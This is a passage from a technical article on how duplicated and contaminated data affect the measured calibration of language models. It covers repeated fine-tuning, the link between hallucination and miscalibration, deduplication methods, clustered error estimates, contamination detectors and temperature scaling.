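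Perplexity on reference solutions to the test problems was about 4.5 times as high after ten passes as after three, which also suggests overconfidence. This is an increase in loss of roughly 1.5 nats per token. Ruan and colleagues attribute it to the training loss, which rewards only the solution in the data and lowers the probability of every alternative, including the first words of other valid solutions. With enough passes, the model puts too much probability on one way of writing the answer, though that way may still lead to the right result.

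They recommend one to four passes, and also tested a loss that multiplies each token's contribution by 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives that token. A token with a probability of 0.99 therefore counts a hundredth as much as usual. After ten passes with this loss, the perplexity of the reference solutions was less than half that from ordinary fine-tuning, with similar accuracy, though lower perplexity alone doesn't establish better calibration.

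### When miscalibration reduces false statements

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, found that repeating training examples can make a model's calibration worse but its output more truthful. They first tested a simple model that generated facts about films, choosing each item based only on the one before it. Giving extra weight to 312 examples, about 6% of the training data, increased miscalibration and in some cases halved the hallucination rate (the share of generated statements that were false).

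The explanation involves monofacts, facts that appear exactly once in the training data. Kalai and Vempala proved in 2024 that, apart from small correction terms,

hallucination rate ≥ monofact rate − miscalibration

The theorem concerns arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, that a model can't work out from other facts. The share of facts in a sample that appear only once (monofacts) estimates how often the next fact from the same source will be new. If 20% of the facts are monofacts, a calibrated model should devote about 20% of its statements to facts it has never seen. But it can't tell which unseen statements are true, and false possibilities far outnumber true ones, so nearly all of that 20% will be false.

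Suppose extra weight on some examples moves half of this probability to facts the model has seen. Known facts now make up 90% of its statements instead of 80%, so the model is miscalibrated by ten percentage points. Its hallucination rate falls from about 20% to about 10%.

There is no contradiction, because calibration in this theorem compares how often the model produces different statements with how often they occur at the source. A model that only repeated one true fact would never hallucinate, but its probabilities would be badly wrong. The result also doesn't conflict with the harm that Ruan and colleagues found, because a model writing freely can stick to facts it knows, while a model answering a particular question can't switch to an easier one.

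The theorem sets only a minimum hallucination rate, so miscalibration doesn't guarantee fewer hallucinations. Miao and Kearns also fine-tuned transformers on invented biographies. In T5-Small, a model from 2019, repeating 5% of the examples ten times near the end of training cut hallucination by about 40%. In two GPT-2 models, late repetition increased hallucination, while early repetition reduced it by 8–10%. Repeating examples at both stages didn't reduce hallucination in any of the models.

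Repetition also held back T5-Small's accuracy on direct questions, which stayed at about the level it had reached before the repetition began. Without repetition, it kept improving. Miao and Kearns warn that a model may bring up the repeated facts too often, and that repetition could interfere with tasks such as arithmetic, where a model has to learn a rule instead of separate facts.

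## Evaluating calibration on data that contain duplicates

A calibration score is an average over a test set, so it depends on which texts the test set contains and how often each one occurs. Repetition can make a model look better or worse calibrated even though the model hasn't changed. An evaluator can guard against this in six steps:

1. State which population of texts the score should describe, for example the documents that a product's users upload.
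2. Find exact and near duplicates in the test set and group them into clusters.
3. Mark the positions where the preceding text matches an earlier passage in the same input.
4. Check whether the test items occur in the model's training data.
5. Report confidence, accuracy and loss separately for each group.
6. Calculate the uncertainty of each figure with every cluster of duplicates as a single unit.

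### Finding the duplicates

A million documents form about 500 billion pairs, too many to compare one by one. Lee and colleagues used two faster methods in their audit of C4 and other collections.

To find exact copies, Lee and colleagues joined all the documents into one long string and built a suffix array, an alphabetical list of every stretch of text that runs from some position to the end of the string. For "banana", the list is "a", "ana", "anana", "banana", "na", "nana". Stretches that begin with the same text, like "ana" and "anana", are next to each other, so one pass through the list finds every repeat. They counted a repeat as a duplicate if it was at least 50 tokens long.

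That threshold misses short texts. In LM1B, a collection of single sentences from the news, 90% of the items have fewer than 50 tokens. It can also miss texts like the flight advertisements, which differ every few words. For these, Lee and colleagues used MinHash, which estimates how many five-token sequences two documents share. The underlying measure is the Jaccard index, the number of sequences that occur in both documents divided by the number that occur in either. MinHash reduces each document to a short signature and proposes a pair for closer comparison only if parts of the signatures agree. With their settings, a pair with a Jaccard index of s became a candidate with probability

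1 − (1 − s^20)^450

The search selects a pair of documents with similarity s as a candidate with probability 99.5% for s = 0.8, 30% for s = 0.7 and under 2% for s = 0.6. A candidate pair counted as duplicates if the number of token edits needed to turn one document into the other was less than a fifth of the longer document's length. *SEDD* (2025) describes a version of this search that runs on GPUs.

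Accepted pairs then form clusters. If document A matches B and B matches C, all three go in the same cluster, even if A and C are less alike. Most clusters in C4 contained two documents, but one contained 250,933.

Test questions also have near-duplicates. In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2025) found them in all seven common benchmarks they examined. PiQA, a test of practical knowledge, asks twice how to close a cabinet, with the answers "push the door shut" and "shut the door". Their filter removed 7,386 of PiQA's 16,113 questions and 4,423 of the 14,042 in MMLU, a widely used exam-style test. These counts overstate the number of true duplicates because they filtered aggressively to be safe. In a calibration study, it is better to keep near-duplicates and record which cluster each belongs to, because deleting them loses information about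 how the model handles different wordings.

When a passage repeats within a context, an evaluator can't delete the second copy without changing the context of everything after it. The evaluator therefore has to keep the copied positions and label them. The label for each position should depend only on the text before it.

### How copied positions flatter the average

Suppose a test has 10,000 positions. At 3,000 of them the preceding text matches an earlier passage, and the model predicts with a confidence of 0.99 and is right 98% of the time. At the other 7,000 its confidence is 0.60 and its accuracy 50%. The expected calibration error is

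0.3 × 0.01 + 0.7 × 0.10 = 0.073

Without the copied positions, the ECE would be 0.10. If copied positions made up 60% of the test, it would be 0.046. The model is the same in all three cases, so a difference in ECE between two collections may reflect only how repetitive they are.

The average also hides overconfidence in the copied group, where the model makes 60 errors in 3,000 predictions but its confidence implies only 30. The extra errors add only 0.003 to the ECE. Log loss makes them easier to see. The table treats each prediction as right or wrong and gives the loss in nats.

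| | Copied positions | Other positions |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence minus accuracy | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| Loss expected from the model's own confidence | 0.056 | 0.673 |
| Actual loss | 0.102 | 0.714 |
| Loss that perfect recalibration would remove | 0.004 | 0.020 |

On copied positions, the actual loss is 82% higher than the model's confidence implies, compared with 6% elsewhere. But the last row shows that correcting the other positions would improve the predictions more than correcting the copied ones. The overconfidence on copied positions is easy to detect but has little effect on average. It matters most where a single wrong token has serious consequences, as in an account number.

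The problem is even harder to see in some other scores than in ECE. The Brier score, for example, is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 or 0). Miscalibration raises it by the square of the gap, which is 0.0001 for the copied positions and 0.01 for the others.

### When one wrong item counts 200 times

Duplicates can also make a calibrated model look overconfident. Suppose a model answers 1,000 test items, each with a confidence of 0.95. Of these, 200 are copies of one item, which it gets wrong. It gets 760 of the other 800 right. Its accuracy is 0.76, so it appears overconfident by 19 percentage points. With the copies merged into one item, it gets 760 of 801 right, an accuracy of 0.949, which nearly matches its confidence.

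If all 1,000 results were independent, the accuracy of 0.76 would have a standard error (the typical size of a chance deviation) of 0.0135. The gap of 0.19 would be 14 standard errors, which would be overwhelming evidence of overconfidence. But the copies always share an outcome, so together they are worth one observation. A common way to express this is the effective sample size. If cluster c contains m(c) items, it is

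(Σ m(c))² / Σ m(c)² = 1,000² / (200² + 800 × 1²) ≈ 24.5

The average over all 1,000 items is therefore about as precise as an average over 24.5 independent items. Merging the copies raises the effective sample size to 801, because each item then has equal weight.

Even the corrected sample size can give a misleading interval. With 24.5 in place of 1,000, the standard error is 0.086, and the usual 95% interval (1.96 standard errors either way) runs from 0.59 to 0.93, which still excludes 0.95. But a perfectly calibrated model would get the repeated item wrong 5% of the time, and its accuracy would then be about 0.76, so this result is weak evidence of miscalibration. The interval fails because it assumes a bell-shaped distribution, while the accuracy here would nearly always be close to either 0.96 or 0.76. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against such intervals for fewer than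 a few hundred data points, and 1,000 items with one dominant cluster can be equivalent to far fewer than that.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends clustered standard errors, which social scientists developed for data of this type. If s(i) is the score on item i and s̄ is the average score, the formula is

SE² = SE²(naive) + (1/n²) Σ (s(i) − s̄)(s(j) − s̄)

where the sum runs over all ordered pairs of different items in the same cluster. If scores within a cluster are unrelated, the extra term is close to zero. In the example, the clustered standard error is 0.15, and the interval runs from 0.46 to 1.06. This includes 0.95, but an accuracy above 1 is impossible, so the approximation is clearly breaking down here too.

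Clustering also matters in ordinary tests. Miller found that it made the standard error 3.05 times as large for DROP, which asks many questions about each passage, and 1.9 times as large for MGSM, which puts the same mathematics problems in several languages. *evalci* (2026) is a Python library for these calculations.

ECE isn't a simple average of item scores, so these formulas don't apply to it directly, but a cluster bootstrap does. The evaluator draws whole clusters at random with replacement until there are as many as in the original data, recalculates the ECE, and repeats this at least a thousand times to see how much it varies. In the example, about 37% of the draws would leave out the repeated item and about 26% would include it at least twice. The resulting 95% interval for accuracy is wide, from roughly 0.54 to 0.96, so the unmerged data provide little evidence about new items.

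### When duplicates should stay

Whether to merge the 200 copies depends on where they came from. If a web crawler saved the same page 200 times, the copies are an accident of data collection, and 0.949 is the better figure. But if the items are a random sample of questions to a help desk, and one question in five is about the same broken form, the model gives those users a wrong answer with 95% confidence. Its accuracy for the help desk is then 0.76, so it is badly overconfident, and merging the copies would hide this.

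The choice of population also changes the uncertainty. If the question about the form will continue to make up a fifth of all requests, its outcome is fixed, because we know the model gets it wrong. Only the other 800 items are a sample from a larger population, so the 95% interval shrinks to 0.76 ± 0.012. The wide bootstrap interval is appropriate if some other item could just as easily have had the 200 copies.

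The same reasoning applies to repeats within a document. Email threads quote earlier messages, contracts restate their clauses, and source files in a project open with the same licence text. If a model's users work with such documents, a test that leaves out the copied positions measures its calibration on text unlike theirs. The copied positions should keep their natural share in the overall score, with separate figures given for the copied and remaining positions. Readers with a different mix of documents can then work out their own average. In the first example, someone whose documents are 10% copied text would expect an ECE of 0.091.

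### Overlap with the training data

Lee and colleagues found that 4.6% of the validation documents in C4 had a near-duplicate in the training portion, as did 14.4% of those in RealNews, a collection of news articles. Benchmarks built from old public texts can overlap far more with training data. According to *Evaluation of LLMs in Speech is Often Flawed* (2025), two thirds of the evaluation sets of LibriSpeech, a standard speech-recognition test, are in the Pile.

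Lee and colleagues measured how this overlap affects existing models. Transformer-XL, trained on LM1B, had a perplexity of 10.1 on validation items with a near-duplicate in the training data and 23.6 on the rest, a difference of about 0.85 nats per token. Some of the difference could arise because duplicated texts are easier to predict, so the researchers also trained models on C4 with and without its duplicates. Smaller models trained with and without duplicates did about equally well on unique validation documents, but those trained without them did worse on the overlapping ones. So at least part of the advantage comes from memorisation.

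Bordt and colleagues deliberately inserted benchmark questions into the training data. A model with 774 million parameters answered 49% of unseen questions correctly, 65% of those it had seen four times and 96% of those it had seen 144 times. The effect faded with further training on new text. When they inserted four copies of each of four benchmarks partway through the training of OLMo-7B, accuracy rose by 17 percentage points on average, but 87% of that gain had disappeared after 13% of the remaining training. Finding a test item in the training data therefore does not show that the item affected the score.

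Written solutions behave somewhat differently from multiple-choice answers. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained models of up to 344 million parameters on data containing between 0 and 3,162 copies of the test portion of MATH, a set of competition problems. A single copy lowered the loss on the reference solutions, but the share of problems solved stayed near the baseline up to about ten copies, then jumped at around 100. From fitted curves, the researchers estimated that even with unlimited computing power, the loss would be 3.59 nats per token with no copies and 0.035 with 316, equivalent to typical probabilities of 0.03 and 0.97 for the right token. When they reworded the problems or changed the numbers, the contaminated models did no better than clean ones.

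### More confident, or miscalibrated?

*PaCoST* (Zhang, Lin and Wan, 2024) tests for contamination by checking whether a model is more confident on a benchmark's original questions than on reworded versions. A language model rewords every question, and the model under test answers both versions. It is then asked whether each answer is correct, and the probability it gives to "Yes" serves as its confidence. A paired t-test, a standard test for differences within pairs, compares the scores for the two versions.

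To validate the test, the researchers fine-tuned two 7-billion-parameter chat models on 1,000 questions from a new benchmark. The p-values were 0.0002 or lower on those questions, and 0.75 and 0.92 on questions the models hadn't seen. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if there were no real effect. The researchers then applied the test to ten open models and six popular benchmarks. Of the 60 combinations, 24 had p-values below 0.05, while chance alone would produce about three.

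A reworded question might also be harder for reasons unrelated to contamination. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) reports that models sometimes fail a question in its original wording but answer a paraphrase correctly, and sometimes do the reverse. These changes mostly cancel out when averaged over many questions, so they are not a serious problem for PaCoST, but paraphrases that are consistently harder would be. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) corrects for this by measuring the same gap between original and reworded questions in a Llama-2 base model that it treats as clean, then subtracting it. Its finding that contamination rarely changes rankings is less reassuring for calibration. If contamination raises every model's accuracy by ten points, their order stays the same, but each model's gap between confidence and accuracy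 may change.

A positive result from PaCoST shows that a model is more confident on the original questions, not that it is overconfident. Suppose contamination raises both confidence and accuracy on a benchmark from 0.60 to 0.95. The model was calibrated before and still is. Its users, however, need it to be calibrated on new questions. If it answers 60% of those correctly with a confidence of 0.60, it is calibrated there too. If its accuracy on them is still 60% but its confidence has risen to 0.80, it is overconfident by 20 points, and its excellent ECE on the benchmark does not reflect this. Ruan and colleagues found that repeated fine-tuning made a model overconfident on separate test problems, which is some reason to expect such a rise. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, also report higher calibration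 error after repeated training.

Comparing a model with a clean version of itself, question by question, can show which answers it has memorised. Sun, Zhan and Gales (2026), in *Uncertainty-based Debiasing and Unlearning for Decontamination*, divide the clean model's probability for the right answer by the contaminated model's. If both give 0.95, the ratio is 1 and the question is easy. If the clean model gives 0.30 and the contaminated model still gives 0.95, the ratio is about 0.32, and most of the confidence comes from contamination. Because clean versions are rarely available, Sun, Zhan and Gales estimate the ratio by training several contaminated models on the same data in different orders. These models tend to disagree more about memorised answers than about easy ones. Only someone who can train the model several times can use this method.

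### Why dropping contaminated items can fail

The obvious remedy is to remove contaminated items and recalculate the score. As a control, *Data-Centric Lessons To Improve Speech-Language Pretraining* (2025) also removes the same number of items at random, 100 times, to see whether removing the contaminated ones lowers accuracy more. On two of its test sets, removing the contaminated items did not lower accuracy more than random removal, and the paper concludes that contamination had no major effect. An evaluator could run the same comparison with ECE instead of accuracy.

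This control can miss contamination that is concentrated in hard questions. Suppose a clean model would get 90% of the easy half of a test right and 50% of the hard half, for a true accuracy of 70%. If the hard questions are all in the training data and memorisation raises accuracy on them to 90%, the test score rises to 90%. The score is still 90% after the contaminated half is removed, so contamination appears to have made no difference, although it added 20 points.

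Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data*, demonstrate this bias with the Hubble models, which come in pairs trained with and without inserted test questions. Their alternative keeps every item but replaces its result with

P(contaminated) × P(right if clean) + (1 − P(contaminated)) × actual result

where the actual result is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. In the example, this would give the hard questions an average of 0.5 and restore the true accuracy of 70%, provided both probabilities were accurate. To calibrate the first, they propose that developers deliberately insert some test items into the training data at known rates. Simple detectors needed only about ten such examples. The probability of a right answer without contamination took much more data to estimate.

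Dropping hard questions can also distort measured calibration. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) asked 11 models to state their confidence in their answers to six sets of questions. The models were overconfident on difficult sets and often underconfident on easy ones. Removing mostly hard questions could therefore make a model look less overconfident even if contamination had not affected its confidence.

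Detectors also miss a lot. In the tests by Wei and colleagues, they could barely distinguish questions with a single inserted copy from clean ones. Given one of each, they ranked the contaminated question higher only 52–56% of the time, when guessing would achieve 50%. With 64 or 256 copies they were right at least 97% of the time. A report of "no evidence of contamination" may therefore mean only that the check was too weak. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, give a rough formula for the number of independent items that a check needs:

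m ≈ (2.486 / (α e))²

Here α is the share of items that were in the model's training data. The detector's strength e is the difference between its average scores on seen and unseen items, divided by the standard deviation of its scores on unseen ones. The constant corresponds to an 80% chance of detection and a 5% false-alarm rate. If e = 0.5 and a tenth of the items are contaminated, the check needs about 2,500 items. With 400 items, it could not reliably detect contamination below about 25%. Shihab and colleagues found the formula unreliable for small samples, for which they recommend simulating the actual test. They also count each cluster of near-duplicates as one item.

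### One temperature or several

Temperature scaling, a common correction for overconfidence, applies a single temperature to all predictions, chosen to minimise the loss on held-out data. In the example with 3,000 copied positions, the best single temperature is about 1.4, if we again treat each prediction as right or wrong. It lowers the ECE from 0.073 to 0.055. But it also lowers confidence on copied positions from 0.99 to 0.965, which makes those predictions underconfident, because their accuracy is 0.98. The other positions are still overconfident by 0.07. Correcting each group separately would fix both errors.

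Predictions on repeated text are most naturally grouped by the length of the match with an earlier passage. In the earlier calculation of justified confidence, copying was right 55% of the time after three matching tokens and 99% after six. If a model gives the copied token a probability of 0.9 in both cases, it is overconfident after three tokens and underconfident after six. No single temperature can correct both errors, because the logits don't distinguish the two cases, but a correction that also uses the match length can.

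Grouping has drawbacks. Errors are rare after long matches, so those groups must be large or use data from neighbouring groups. Length is also only a rough guide to the strength of a match. The data used to fit the correction must not share any clusters with the data used to test it. Otherwise, a correction fitted to one copy of a document is tested on another copy and will look better than it is.

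Results on few-shot prompts, which give a model worked examples before the real question, suggest that finer grouping alone may not be enough for good calibration. *A Study on the Calibration of In-context Learning* (2023) tried three ways of setting the temperature for LLaMA models: one for all prompts, one for each number of examples and one for each individual prompt. None gave satisfactory calibration. The study also found that repeating a single labelled example eight times in the prompt, instead of including it once, raised LLaMA-7B's accuracy from 78% to 90% but also raised its ECE from 0.28 to 0.40.

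If the figures are correct, the higher ECE mostly reflects underconfidence, not overconfidence caused by repetition. A model that is right 90% of the time can be overconfident by at most ten percentage points on average, even if its confidence is always 1, so at least 0.30 of the 0.40 must be underconfidence. A temperature above 1, the usual remedy for overconfidence, would have made the underconfidence worse. These prompts differ from ordinary documents, and we still lack a direct comparison of a single temperature with corrections by match length.

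### Judging a published calibration claim

- Check what "confidence" means. It can be the probability of the next token, the probability of "Yes" when the model judges its own answer, or a number that the model states in words. A model can be calibrated in one sense and not in another.
- Look for the direction of the error. ECE has none, so Michael and colleagues also report average confidence minus accuracy. Across their question sets, the models were 88% confident and 79% accurate.
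- See whether the score suits the claim. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) ranks the calibration of 15 models by Brier score, which also rewards accuracy. For copied text, look for log loss and for narrow bins close to 1.
- Count the clusters as well as the items. Miller recommends reporting both numbers with every score. If one cluster holds a large share of the items, ask for the result with its copies merged.
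- Compare the test data with the intended use. A score from text without repeats reveals little about email threads or contracts, and an overall average reveals little about either unless the copied positions have their own figures.
- Ask how the evaluators checked for contamination and how much the check could have detected. Questions that have never been public, like the 200 in ConfidenceBench, are safer than old benchmarks.
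- Question any argument about which way contamination shifts the result. *Calibrated Confidence Estimation for Tabular Question Answering* (2026) acknowledges that one of its benchmarks is almost certainly in the models' training data and probably inflates their confidence, and concludes that its findings of overconfidence are conservative. That follows only if contamination raised accuracy by more than it raised confidence.
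- If the claim is that a correction improved calibration, make sure that no duplicates connect the data used to fit it with the data used to test it, and that copied text improved along with the average.
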